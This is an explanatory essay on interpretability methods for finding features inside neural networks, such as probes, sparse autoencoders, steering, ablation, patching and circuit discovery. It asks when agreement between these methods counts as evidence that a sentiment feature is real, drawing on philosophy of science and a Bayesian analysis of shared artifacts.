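# Agreement between independent methods as evidence for features inside neural networks

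## Internal features and the methods that look for them

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. Much of this work involves looking for features, which are properties, such as the sentiment of a sentence, that the network represents internally and, on stronger readings of the word, uses in its computation. Researchers have several families of methods for finding features, and sometimes two or more of them identify the same internal structure. This is called convergence, and researchers often cite it as evidence that a feature is real rather than a by-product of the method that found it. The strength of this evidence depends on what each method does to a model and what it returns.

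### Activations and directions

A language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. Almost all current language models are transformers, which pass every token through a stack of layers. At each layer and token position, the model computes a vector of numbers called the activation. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that is very small by current standards, has 12 layers and activations of 768 numbers. One can picture such an activation as a point in a 768-dimensional space, and a direction as a line through that space.

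Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the numbers at each position separately. Neither overwrites earlier results. Both add their output to a running sum, the residual stream, so that after layer l it holds

hₗ = h₀ + (attention₁ + MLP₁) + … + (attentionₗ + MLPₗ)

Here h₀ is the token's vector as it enters the stack, and the formula leaves out a rescaling step. Because the stream is a sum, a researcher can work out how much each component added to it. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), points out that no operation singles out the individual coordinates of the residual stream. If the whole space is rotated and the weights are adjusted to match, the model computes the same thing. There is therefore no reason to expect a concept to lie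 on a single coordinate, so researchers look for it along arbitrary directions.

The linear representation hypothesis is that concepts correspond to directions. An early hint came from word vectors, in which "king" minus "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman". Barez and colleagues divide the hypothesis into two parts, either of which could hold without the other. The first is that the projection of an activation onto the direction measures how strongly the concept is present, and the second is that adding the direction to the activation changes the model's behaviour accordingly. Models also seem to hold many more features than they have dimensions, an idea known as the superposition hypothesis. This would force the directions to overlap a little, so a direction for sentiment may pick up traces of unrelated concepts.

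Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, separate a strong version, on which all features are directions, from a weak version, on which some are. One counterexample to the strong version is that language models place the days of the week on a circle. The weak version has plenty of support, including evidence from film-review sentiment, but it is so loose that hardly any result could refute it. They propose stating each claim relative to a model, a location inside it, a definition of the feature and a dataset. Experiments on a model of the board game Othello show why the definition matters. Simple classifiers applied to its activations recovered whether a piece was black or white with 62–75% accuracy, and whether it was "mine" or "yours" with 99%. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) treats the hypothesis as a family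 of hypotheses that differ in which representations they count as the same.

### One concept, several methods

Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, tried most of the main methods on one harmless concept, sentiment. They wrote templated film reviews such as "I thought this movie was incredible, I enjoyed it", followed by an unfinished conclusion, and matching negative reviews with words like "horrible" and "hated". Two groups of inputs that differ in the concept under study form a contrast set. The families of methods differ in what a researcher has to supply, what they return, and whether the researcher intervenes in the model while it runs.

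| Method | Input | Output | Question | Observes or intervenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Activations with labels | A direction and an accuracy | Can a simple classifier read the concept? | Observes |
| Difference in means | Activations on a contrast set | A direction | How do the two groups differ on average? | Observes |
| Sparse autoencoder | Activations without labels | A dictionary of directions | Which few directions add up to each activation? | Observes |
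| Steering | A direction and a strength | A change in output | Does adding the direction change behaviour? | Intervenes |
| Directional ablation | A direction | A change in output | Does behaviour depend on the direction? | Intervenes |
| Activation patching | Pairs of prompts | A score for each component | Which components carry the difference? | Intervenes |
| Circuit discovery | Pairs of prompts and a measure of behaviour | A set of components and connections | Which parts together produce the behaviour? | Mostly intervenes |
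| Importance scores | Weights and example inputs | A ranking of weights | Which weights matter most for a task? | Observes, until someone removes the weights |

### Methods that observe

Tigges and colleagues built their probe by fitting a logistic regression to the activations at the adjective. The regression learns a weight vector w such that w·h is high when the activation h comes from a positive review and low when it comes from a negative one. The probe's direction is w scaled to length one. They then projected activations from ordinary web text onto this direction and took the most extreme 0.1% of tokens at either end. GPT-4's labels matched the sign of the projection for 89% of these tokens, a good result for a direction fitted on a few dozen adjectives.

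Such accuracy shows that sentiment can be decoded from the activations, but not whether the model uses what the probe decodes. Barez and colleagues point out that later layers may not use the information, or that the probe may detect something merely correlated with the concept.

Difference in means needs no training. It subtracts the average activation on the negative reviews from the average on the positive ones, and the result is the direction. *Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) uses lists of positive and negative words instead of reviews.

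A difference in means is closely related to some linear probes. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, write the mean difference as Δμ and the Fisher discriminant, a classical linear classifier, as Σ⁻¹Δμ, where Σ describes how the activations scatter within each group. Suppose the two groups differ by one unit along each of two axes, with a variance of 1 along the first axis and 9 along the second. The mean difference is (1, 1), but the classifier gives less weight to the noisier axis and points along (1, 1/9), about 39 degrees away. If the scatter were equal in every direction, the two directions would coincide. Because both methods start from the same two averages, agreement between a probe of this kind and a difference in means partly reflects the shape of the scatter.

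A sparse autoencoder (SAE) starts without labels. It is a second, smaller network that rewrites each activation h as a sum Dz, where the columns of D are a large dictionary of directions and z holds their coefficients. In the standard version, training minimises

‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

which is the reconstruction error plus a penalty that pushes most coefficients to zero. The researcher then looks at the inputs on which a dictionary entry is active and gives it a name. For film reviews the yield might be one entry for praise, another for disgust and a third for disappointment, and no single axis from bad to good. Tigges and colleagues themselves suspected that their direction would split in this way. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) connects the two kinds of result: it selects SAE features that turn negative text positive and compares each feature's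 rank with its similarity to a probe's direction.

Even when a sparse autoencoder (SAE) reconstructs a network's activations well, other dictionaries of features may do so too. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), a paper on causal claims in interpretability, classifies the results of SAEs and probes as evidence of association. Researchers have to intervene on the activations to show that changing them would change the output.

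### Methods that intervene

Steering replaces the activation h with h + αv, where v is the direction and α the strength. Tigges and colleagues had GPT-2 small continue a glowing review while they added increasingly negative multiples of the sentiment direction. The continuations gradually became more negative, and were extremely negative by a multiple of −17. Tigges and colleagues were rightly wary of pushing activations outside their normal range, because a hard enough push in almost any direction disturbs the output. To account for this, Sadeghi and Becker steer with each direction just strongly enough to shift the model's predictions on neutral sentences by the same small amount, then compare the effects on sentiment.

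Directional ablation removes the part of h that lies along v. If v has length one, it replaces h with h − (h·v)v. Tigges and colleagues did this at every layer and token of Pythia-2.8b, an open research model, on sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of film reviews with human labels. They used only sentences that the model had classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. Ablation reduced it to 62%, where guessing would give 50%. Ablating random directions changed accuracy by less than 1%.

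A newer experiment, reported by Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, found a much smaller effect. They built directions for eight emotions and removed the space these directions span from two small Qwen2.5 models. On film-review sentences, this lowered accuracy by 0.66 and 0.57 percentage points more than removing random spaces matched for size of disturbance, and neither difference was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The two results do not contradict each other, because Khan and colleagues took their directions from emotion labels and intervened at one layer, whereas the larger effect came from directions fitted to the model's own sentiment outputs and removed at every layer. Anyone who claims that a model "depends on its sentiment direction" therefore has to specify the direction and the layers involved.

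Activation patching works with pairs of prompts, such as "This movie was great" and "This movie was terrible". The researcher runs the model on both, copies one component's activation from the first run into the second, and measures how far the second output moves towards the first. Repeating this for each component shows where in the network the difference between the prompts affects the output.

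Distributed alignment search (DAS) swaps only the value along one direction, and adjusts that direction until the swap changes the model's answer as much as possible. Unlike a probe, it finds directions by intervening on the model. The difference showed when Tigges and colleagues took directions from templated reviews in Pythia-1.4b and tested them on real reviews. Swapping along the DAS direction flipped the verdict in 53.5% of cases, compared with 17.4% for the difference in means, 16.8% for the probe and 0.6% for a random direction.

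Circuit discovery extends patching to the connections between components. A common procedure works backwards from the output and keeps only the connections whose replacement changes the behaviour by more than a threshold. Faster versions estimate these changes from gradients. For the templated reviews in GPT-2 small, Tigges and colleagues found a circuit of nine attention heads. Some copy sentiment information from the adjective and the verb to the later word "movie", and others carry it from there, or directly from the sentiment words, to the end of the prompt. A threshold of 5% damage gave six of these heads and lower thresholds added the other three, so which heads are included depends partly on the choice of threshold.

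They also used the circuit to check the direction. Patching the whole circuit at the adjective and verb flipped 97% of verdicts, while patching it only along the sentiment direction flipped 58.3%. The direction therefore carries much, but not all, of what the circuit passes on.

### Weights, fine-tuning and adversarial inputs

Unlike activations, a trained model's weights stay the same for every input. Importance scores rank these weights by how much they matter for a task. *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models* (2026) describes SNIP as using gradients to estimate how much the model's loss (its error on the task) would change if a given weight were zero. *Math Neurosurgery* (2024) uses Wanda, which needs no gradients, to find weights that matter for arithmetic and other mathematics. The paper gives Wanda's score as |W|·‖X‖, the size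 of the weight times the size of the activations that reach it. A weight of 0.1 with an input of size 50 scores 5, so it outranks a weight of 1 with an input of size 2, which scores 2.

For film reviews, either method would return a list of individual weights ranked by score, and the researcher would decide how many of the top weights to call the sentiment region. Computing the scores only observes the model, but the researcher can intervene by setting the top weights to zero and checking whether the model still recognises a bad review.

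Researchers can also identify weights that matter for a narrow task by measuring what changes during fine-tuning, which is further training on that task. In *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned RoBERTa, an older language model, to classify film reviews. They then copied the new values of a few weights into the original model, leaving the rest unchanged. With at most 0.01% of the weights copied (fewer than 8,500), the hybrid reached 92.4% accuracy, compared with 92.3% for the fully fine-tuned model.

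Panigrahi and colleagues used optimisation to choose those weights. Equally small sets made up of the weights that had moved furthest did much worse. When they fine-tuned with a different training algorithm, AdamW, no comparably small set worked well unless they added a penalty on the total change. The location of the weights therefore depends on the training procedure as well as the task. Researchers can also compare activations before and after fine-tuning, which is called model diffing, but Barez and colleagues warn that a feature that looks new may be an old one whose direction has rotated.

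An adversarial input is designed to make a model fail. For example, adding a certain phrase to a scathing review might lead the model to label it positive. The wrong label alone doesn't show what happened inside the model, but a researcher can record the activations with and without the phrase and measure how far they moved along a known sentiment direction. A large shift would connect the failure to that direction, while a flipped label with no shift would suggest that the model has another way of choosing the label. The best-known measurements of this kind concern refusal, in which a chat model declines a request.

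### The argument from agreement

Tigges and colleagues used five methods to derive a sentiment direction in the first layer of GPT-2 small: a probe, difference in means, DAS, k-means clustering and principal component analysis. The last two need no labels. They compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 100% for identical directions and 0% for perpendicular ones. The probe and difference-in-means directions had a similarity of 99.1%. The least similar pair, DAS and k-means, had a similarity of 72.6%, while a random direction had at most 2.4% with any of the five. Tigges and colleagues took this to suggest that all five were "noisy approximations of the same singular direction".

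The inference is natural, and they had reservations about it themselves. They asked whether they had found a universal sentiment direction or only the main component of several directions that serve different tasks. Besides, all five methods had worked from the same kind of adjective in the same template. Researchers reason in the same way about other features and other methods, and the argument has this general form:

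1. The methods are independent of one another.
2. They found the same structure.
3. So much agreement is unlikely unless the feature is real.
4. Therefore the feature is probably real.

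## What it means to say that a feature is real

The argument from agreement concludes that a feature is "probably real", and researchers mean quite different things by this. Someone who thinks that GPT-2 small has a real sentiment feature might hold any of these claims:

1. Decodability: a simple classifier can read sentiment from the activations.
2. Control: changing the structure changes the model's output.
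3. Use: the model relies on the structure when nobody intervenes.
4. Uniqueness: no other structure would fit the evidence as well.
5. Naturalness: the structure is one of the units in which the model computes, and not a fragment or a bundle of them.
6. Correct label: "sentiment" is the right name for it.

The claims get stronger roughly in this order. The order is not strict, since a structure can be unique without the model using it.

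Joshi and colleagues recommend that researchers name their estimand, which is the quantity that would answer their question. For a sentiment probe, the estimand is how well a classifier can predict sentiment from activations, and for a steering experiment, it is how much the output changes when someone adds a vector to those activations.

Evidence is often consistent with several hypotheses. Suppose a researcher fits y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ to data in which x₁ and x₂ are always equal. The data may fix the sum of the weights at 3, but weights of 1 and 2 fit exactly as well as weights of 3 and 0. All the pairs that add up to 3 form an equivalence class, a set of hypotheses that fit the evidence equally well. Only the sum is identifiable. More data of the same kind would not help the researcher find the individual weights, because that requires cases in which x₁ changes while x₂ stays the same.

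### Decodability, control and use

The evidence for decodability is a probe's accuracy on new examples, compared with its accuracy on meaningless labels. The comparison matters because probes can memorise. Joshi and colleagues discuss BERT, an older language model, from which a linear probe predicts parts of speech with more than 97% accuracy. Hewitt and Liang showed in 2019 that similar probes also score well on random labels. Elazar and colleagues then removed the information that part-of-speech probes rely on, and BERT's performance at predicting words barely changed. Parts of speech are decodable from BERT, but BERT may make little use of them. Barez and colleagues, however, read a weak ablation effect as a sign that the model might express the concept through other, redundant features.

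A direction controls the output, under the conditions tested, if adding more of it shifts the output steadily and random directions have much less effect. But the model may not use that direction when no one intervenes. Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is +1 for positive reviews and −1 for negative ones, but has no effect on later layers. The second strongly affects the model's verdict but is 0 on all ordinary inputs. A researcher takes a negative review's activation, (−1, 0), and changes its component along the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2 to match that of a positive review. This moves the activation to (0, 1) and flips the verdict, even though the model uses neither coordinate to judge ordinary reviews.

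Makelov and colleagues called this kind of result an interpretability illusion. The assumption that fails is that patching does not activate dormant parallel circuits, which *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) calls "pathway exclusivity".

Use is what most people have in mind when they say that a model represents something. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) defines a representation as an internal component whose function is to carry information about something outside the system and so drive appropriate behaviour. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, take three criteria from earlier work by Jacqueline Harding:

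- Information: the activations carry enough information about the property for a probe to succeed.
- Use: removing that information makes the model worse at the relevant task.
- Misrepresentation: copying the information in from another input makes the model more likely to mistake this input for one that has the property.

The sentiment experiments of Tigges and colleagues meet all three criteria if one pools results from several models, because a probe worked, ablation hurt accuracy and swapping values flipped verdicts. But the diagonal direction in the toy example would pass the same tests. A probe can read sentiment from it, and ablating it moves a positive review from (1, 0) to (0.5, −0.5), which changes the second coordinate, the one later layers read. The problem shows up only when the researcher removes each coordinate separately and neither removal changes anything. A good test of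 use therefore also checks that the part of the direction later layers read varies with the concept on ordinary inputs.

### Uniqueness, naturalness and labels

Suppose a model uses a plane in activation space, with one axis for praise and another for disgust. If both axes are rotated by 45 degrees within the plane, they still span it. A classifier given a review's position in the plane performs equally well with either pair of axes, and ablating the plane does the same damage. Joshi and colleagues conclude that such evidence identifies the plane but gives no reason to attach meanings to particular axes within it.

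A similar freedom helps explain why different SAE dictionaries can reconstruct the same activations. Let r(h) be the coefficients for an activation h, and let q rebuild the activation from them. One can insert any invertible transformation a between the two, because

q(a(a⁻¹(r(h)))) = q(r(h))

A dictionary can be transformed so that it gives the same reconstruction with different coefficients. The sparsity penalty excludes many such transformations, but it can still leave alternative dictionaries. Other methods also allow alternatives. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, found multiple circuits that perfectly reproduced the behaviour of very small networks. Similarly, a steering vector keeps its effect if one adds a component that later layers do not use.

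To establish uniqueness, a researcher has to either search every alternative, which is feasible only in tiny networks, or prove that the data and assumptions leave only one possibility. Joshi and colleagues give sparse shift autoencoders as an example of a method with such a proof. These autoencoders train on pairs of inputs that differ in an unknown number of concepts. If the differences are varied enough, a theorem guarantees that the method recovers those concepts, up to their order and scale. The theorem doesn't show that the model uses them.

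A method's answer can be unique but unnatural. If sentiment and topic always change together in the training pairs, perhaps because every horror film gets a bad review, the method returns the two combined and cannot separate them.

It is less clear what would count as evidence of a natural unit. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) sets the standard that features and concepts should correspond one to one. If a dictionary has fewer features than the layer has concepts, it must miss some concepts or make one feature cover several. If it has more, some features may never activate meaningfully. This standard assumes that each layer has an ideal number of concepts, which a sceptic about natural units would deny. The sceptic can cite an experiment by Leask and colleagues, summarised by Lin and Liu. About a third of the features in a larger SAE were absent from a smaller one trained on the same data,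 and features of the larger SAE decomposed into combinations of features from the smaller one. If SAEs of every size had returned the same features, it would be much more plausible that those features are natural units.

*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) distinguishes two claims about units that different models share. The strong claim is that all models converge on the same fundamental units. The weak claim is that features depend on the task, the data and the architecture, so models learn similar features when those conditions are similar. Finding the same feature in two models with similar training supports only the weak claim.

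Even a natural unit can have the wrong label. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* requires a human-interpretable feature to activate reliably when its concept is in the input, and to change the same concept in the output when manipulated. The "coffee" feature of the title would fail the first requirement, though it might still be a good feature for words that begin with "coff". There may also be features that no human label fits, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi call alien concepts.

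Joshi and colleagues hold that a label applies to a feature only together with the contrast set used to name it. If the honest answers in a contrast set are also the formal ones, "honesty" and "formality" fit the feature equally well. Telling them apart requires a second contrast set, with casual honest answers and formal dishonest ones. The "sentiment" label for the direction found with templated film reviews has the same weakness, because "would recommend this film" also fits the templates.

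### How papers word their claims

Researchers often don't specify which of these claims they are making. Joshi and colleagues sort claims by Judea Pearl's causal ladder, whose three levels are association, intervention and counterfactual. A counterfactual claim concerns what would have happened in one particular case. Researchers can test such a claim about an activation by rerunning the same prompt with that activation changed. Claims about concepts are harder to test. For example, to find out what the model would have written if a review had been less positive, researchers must decide whether the review's topic, length and tone stay fixed, and they can't get that decision from the network.

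In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues used language models to rate 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers on this ladder, once for what the method can establish and once for what the wording suggests. Probing counted as association, and patching and steering as intervention. Verbs such as "encodes" and phrases such as "the circuit" counted as counterfactual. The wording suggested a higher level than the method can establish in 53.5% of the claims with valid scores, and was two levels higher in 12.4%. With a more lenient reading of conventional phrases, the first figure fell to 47%. Agreement between the ratings of the wording was moderate (0.56, where 1 is perfect), so the first figure is best read as "about half".

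Some strongly worded claims had good evidence behind them. One paper described its result as "fully reverse-engineering" an algorithm, and several groups later replicated the result. Joshi and colleagues cite the paper's multiple converging methods as one reason readers are less likely to be misled.

Lin and Liu looked for identification assumptions, which are conditions that must hold for a causal claim to follow from the data, in ten well-known papers on circuits, patching, SAEs, causal abstraction (the framework behind DAS) and probing. Pathway exclusivity is one such assumption. Econometricians normally state these assumptions when they make a causal claim. For each paper, a single coder summarised the abstract, searched the main text for relevant passages, wrote a justification and assigned codes on four questions.

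| Question | Result for the ten papers |
|---|---|
| Does the abstract make a causal claim and give its basis? | 2 made an explicit claim and 8 an implicit one; none gave the basis |
| Does the main text state the identification assumptions? | None had a dedicated section, 6 discussed them in part, 4 did not state them |
| Does the paper test its assumptions? | None had a test that could refute them, 3 had a partial sensitivity analysis, 7 had nothing |
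| Does a validation score stand in for an assumption? | Yes in 5, partly in 3, no in 2 |

The most telling result, in the last row, is that half of the papers treated a validation score as support for a causal claim without separately stating what else would have to be true. Such a score might measure, for example, how well a circuit reproduces the model's outputs. The two papers that kept the score and the causal claim separate were both about how validation can fail. No paper had a dedicated section, which is less surprising because interpretability has no convention of including one.

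The sample is small and Lin and Liu picked it by hand, so the counts are weak evidence about the field as a whole. They added a second audit of 30 papers with two coders, which again found no dedicated section. But the coders read only abstracts and details such as title and venue, which would be unlikely to reveal one. The coders found that 19 or 26 papers used validation scores in place of assumptions, depending on how one resolves their disagreements.

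### Realism, pragmatism and equivalence classes

Realists about features think that a trained network has one correct decomposition, whether or not anyone finds it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare features to subatomic particles, unseen entities that scientists posit to explain what they observe. They use the term "ur-explanation" for the ideal explanation of a network's behaviour in terms of its own learned structures.

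An appendix to a longer version of *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* supports this view with the no-miracles argument, which the philosopher Hilary Putnam used to defend realism about science. Putnam argued that if scientific theories were far from the truth, their success at predicting new observations would be a miracle. Ayonrinde and Jaburi first apply this argument to networks, which predict new data very well, so their internal representations probably correspond to something in the world. They then apply it to researchers' explanations of networks. If an explanation correctly predicts the activations at each layer, and those activations pass causal tests of representation, the explanation is probably close to the ur-explanation.

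An explanation's success gives some reason to think that it captures something real, but much less reason to think that it is the only explanation that does. Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics posit different entities and make identical predictions, as Méloux and colleagues point out, so the success of one cannot count against the other. Success is also weaker evidence if many false explanations would have passed the same test. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that the best explanation depends partly on the concepts and purposes of the person who wants it. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) returns sparse, linear features because its designers assumed that features are sparse and linear.

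Pragmatists treat an explanation as a model of the network and judge it by how well it helps them predict and control the network. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) announced that the company's interpretability team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to work measured on proxy tasks, which are testable stand-ins for a larger goal. This approach is attractive because researchers can make progress without settling what features are. When Makelov and colleagues raised the problem of dormant pathways, Wu and colleagues replied, in part, that explanations found with DAS still predicted and controlled behaviour, which is a good answer for someone who wants only prediction and control.

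The main objection is that success on a proxy may not carry over. Joshi and colleagues cite probes on SAE features that failed when the data changed, and edits to a model's knowledge that reverted when someone paraphrased the question. They argue that a proxy justifies broader conclusions only if it rules out internal explanations that would solve the proxy but fail at the real goal. A pragmatist can reply that the remedy is to test under more conditions, and Joshi and colleagues agree that this helps. The remaining dispute is over how much to trust a method in untested situations, which matter a great deal for safety.

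*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) offers a stricter pragmatism. Its title refers to a study in which standard analyses of brain scans found apparent signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. Some interpretability methods similarly produce plausible explanations of randomly initialised networks. The paper proposes treating an explanation as a set of parameters in a statistical model, estimating them from the network's computations, reporting the uncertainty and testing the result against explicit alternatives. Identifiability then matters to pragmatists too, because an estimate is of little use if very different values fit equally well.

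Joshi and colleagues favour the view that evidence picks out an equivalence class, and that researchers know the structure its members share. For example, Cartesian and polar coordinates describe the same geometry, and neither is more real than the other. How narrow the class has to be depends on the task. Classifying inputs only requires knowing a representation up to changes that keep the groups linearly separable. Steering requires knowing the right subspace, and editing a single piece of knowledge requires knowing the individual elements.

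The class also depends on what researchers can do. Joshi and colleagues give the example of two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, which look and weigh the same but respond differently to a magnet. A realist will answer that the filing was magnetised all along, and that a class defined by the available tools describes the tools as much as the network. Also, nobody can list the members of the equivalence class for a large language model, and the theorems that would narrow it rest on assumptions that may not hold in practice.

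Still, this view fits the argument from agreement best. Joshi and colleagues distinguish whether SAEs, probes and DAS converge on equivalent features from whether any of them has found the true variables, and they consider the first question more tractable. The five similar sentiment directions in GPT-2 small are evidence on that first question. All five could belong to a class of directions that separate "incredible" from "horrible" in one template, and the model might use only one of them, or none.

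## Why agreement between methods can be evidence

Scientists relied on agreement between methods long before anyone looked for features in neural networks. Philosophers of science call this kind of argument "robustness" or "triangulation". They mostly accept that agreement can be evidence, but disagree about what makes methods independent and how strong the evidence is.

### The argument from coincidence

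The standard example is the physicist Jean Perrin's work on Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in one mole (a standard quantity of a substance). In the early twentieth century, when some scientists still doubted that atoms existed, Perrin compared values of this number derived from very different phenomena, including radioactivity and the jittering of tiny grains in a liquid (Brownian motion). The values roughly agreed. Stegenga and Menon (2017), in *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, quote the philosopher Wesley Salmon's comment that "such agreement would be miraculous if matter were not composed of molecules and atoms". Salmon stressed how varied the substances and phenomena were. If each method had gone wrong in its own way, we would expect the values to scatter.

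Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, turned this reasoning into a general procedure. A researcher derives, identifies or measures something in several independent ways and looks for what stays the same across them. The researcher then works out how far this sameness extends and explains where it fails. Wimsatt calls whatever stays the same "robust" and treats robustness as a criterion of reality. For example, we see and feel the edges of a table in the same place, and hardly any illusion could fool both senses in the same way.

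Several separate routes to a conclusion are better than one long route. If an argument has m steps and each fails with probability p, the whole argument succeeds with probability (1 − p)ᵐ. With ten steps and p = 0.1, this is only 0.35. If there are m separate routes and each fails with probability p, they all fail with probability pᵐ. With three routes and p = 0.1, this is 0.001. Both formulas assume that the failures are independent. Wimsatt warns that researchers often presume this on little evidence, which can make a result look robust when it is not.

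Hacking gives a more concrete example in *Microscopes*, a chapter of his 1983 book *Representing and Intervening*. Electron microscopes showed small dots, called "dense bodies", in blood platelets, and biologists wanted to know whether the dots were part of the cell or a product of the microscope. They mounted slices of platelet on a tiny metal grid with a letter in each square, photographed them with an electron microscope, and then photographed the same squares with a fluorescence microscope. The dots had the same arrangement in both photographs. Electron transmission and fluorescence have almost no physics in common, so Hacking thought it would be a "preposterous coincidence" if both had produced the same false pattern. Richard Skaer, Hacking's mentor in the laboratory, had expected the dots to be artifacts but changed his mind within five minutes of examining the photographs.

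The match was persuasive partly because it was so specific. Two unrelated errors can easily produce the same yes-or-no answer, but they would hardly ever produce the same arrangement of dots. The conclusion was also modest, since "dense body" only meant something that shows up in an electron microscope without staining, and the agreement did not show what the bodies were or did. Similarly, agreement between interpretability methods could support the existence of a structure without settling how to label it.

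Hacking distinguishes this argument from the broader no-miracles argument for the truth of scientific theories, because this one concerns only whether the dots were in the cell or came from the apparatus. He does not think agreement is conclusive or the only reason to trust a microscope. Biologists can also inject fluid into a cell and watch what happens, or test the microscope on the grid. The grid's makers draw it at a large size and then shrink it photographically, so biologists know what the microscope should show.

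### What varied methods rule out

Kuorikoski and Marchionni (2016), in *Evidential Diversity and the Triangulation of Phenomena*, object to the talk of miracles because a mistaken assumption shared by all the methods would explain their agreement without one. On their account, varied methods are valuable mainly because they rule out the artifacts of any one method. A result from one method might be an error characteristic of that method. If a second method that is not prone to such errors gives the same result, they are no longer a good explanation of it. This requires "reliability independence", which means that an error in one method does not make an error in the other more likely.

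Whether two methods are independent in this sense depends on the question they are used to answer. Functional MRI tracks oxygen in the blood, while magnetoencephalography tracks the small currents that neurons produce. The two are fairly independent as evidence about which area of the brain is active. However, researchers using either method rely on the same hypotheses about where functions are located to infer what mental function the area performs, so agreement between the scans adds much less evidence about that function. Similarly, two interpretability methods might be independent as evidence that a direction affects the output, but not as evidence that the direction stands for honesty.

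*Evidential Variety and Mixed-Methods Research in Social Science* (Kuorikoski and Marchionni, 2023) argues that variety of evidence matters, rather than variety of data or methods. Its main case is a dispute over whether people in economic experiments really care about fairness. Players often turn down an unfair offer even though they lose money by doing so, and some economists suspect that the artificial setting causes this behaviour. Scanning players' brains during the same game can't rule this out, because whatever feature of the experiment drives the behaviour would drive the brain activity too. Researchers get more independent evidence by changing the game, or by giving players a drug that alters their emotional responses.

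The philosopher Robert Hudson, a persistent critic of robustness, thinks this account has an absurd consequence. If independence alone makes agreement count as evidence, researchers could triangulate with a single method by using it repeatedly. Kuorikoski and Marchionni accept this consequence but deny that it is absurd. For example, the best way to estimate the average height of a population is to take many independent, unbiased samples, and adding a different method would only make the estimate worse. But most methods have systematic errors, and repetition reproduces them.

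### How much three agreeing methods are worth

Suppose a proposed feature has a 20% chance of being real before anyone tests it. Each method reports a hit with probability 0.8 if the feature exists and 0.3 if it does not. The likelihood ratio of a hit, which measures how strongly it favours the feature, is 0.8/0.3, or about 2.67. By Bayes' theorem, the odds after a hit equal the odds before it times this ratio. The prior odds are 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, so one hit raises them to 0.67, a probability of 0.40.

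If three methods are independent given the truth, their probabilities multiply:

P(3 hits | feature) = 0.8³ = 0.512

P(3 hits | no feature) = 0.3³ = 0.027

The likelihood ratio is now about 19. It raises the odds to 4.74 and the probability to 0.83.

Stegenga and Menon call the required condition conditional probabilistic independence. For someone who already knows whether the hypothesis is true, learning one result must not change the probability of another. The results can still be correlated for everyone else, just as newspaper and radio reports of a baseball game tend to agree because both depend on the game. They prove that under this condition, two results that each support a hypothesis support it more strongly together than either does alone.

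Now suppose that the condition fails when there is no feature. With probability 0.2, a shared artifact (a cause of agreement that lies in the methods, data or analysis) makes every method report a hit. Otherwise, each method reports a false hit independently with probability 0.125. Each method's overall rate of false hits is the same as before, because 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.3. But the methods now go wrong together much more often:

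P(3 hits | no feature) = 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125³ ≈ 0.202

The likelihood ratio falls from 19 to about 2.5, and three hits raise the probability only to 0.39, slightly lower than after a single hit. A researcher who had carefully measured each method's error rate separately could not tell the two situations apart. They would need to measure how often the methods report hits together when there is nothing to find.

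Adding more methods that share the artifact does not solve the problem. For n methods, the likelihood ratio is

P(n hits | feature) / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125ⁿ)

The top line is a probability, so it is at most 1. The bottom line is greater than 0.2, because the artifact alone makes all n methods agree that often. The ratio therefore cannot exceed 1/0.2 = 5, however many methods agree, and with a prior of 0.2 the probability of the feature cannot exceed 0.56. More generally, if a shared artifact has probability a when there is no feature, the ratio cannot exceed 1/a.

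The table gives the probability that the feature is real when every method reports a hit. The last column assumes that methods always detect a real feature, which is the most favourable case.

| Number of methods | Independent methods | Shared artifact | Shared artifact, no missed features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.39 | 0.55 |
| 5 | 0.97 | 0.29 | 0.56 |
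| 10 | over 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.56 |

The third column declines because each method misses a real feature a fifth of the time. All ten methods would detect a real feature only 11% of the time, whereas the artifact makes all ten agree 20% of the time when there is no feature. Unanimous agreement among the ten is therefore a reason to suspect the artifact.

A researcher with three hits from methods that share the artifact should therefore choose the fourth method carefully. Another hit from a method with the same weakness lowers the probability from 0.39 to 0.34, while a hit from an equally accurate method that the artifact does not affect raises it to 0.63. If only two of the original three methods give hits, the probability is 0.75, higher than with three hits, because this artifact would have produced hits from all three. Real artifacts rarely affect methods so uniformly, so the 0.75 figure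 shouldn't be taken too literally.

The other remedy is to reduce *a*, the probability of a shared artifact. If researchers can show that *a* is at most 1%, the ceiling on the likelihood ratio rises to 100, enough to raise a prior of 0.2 to 0.96. This is why Stegenga and Menon worry about shared assumptions that might well be false, but not about a shared theory that is well established, such as the wave theory of light.

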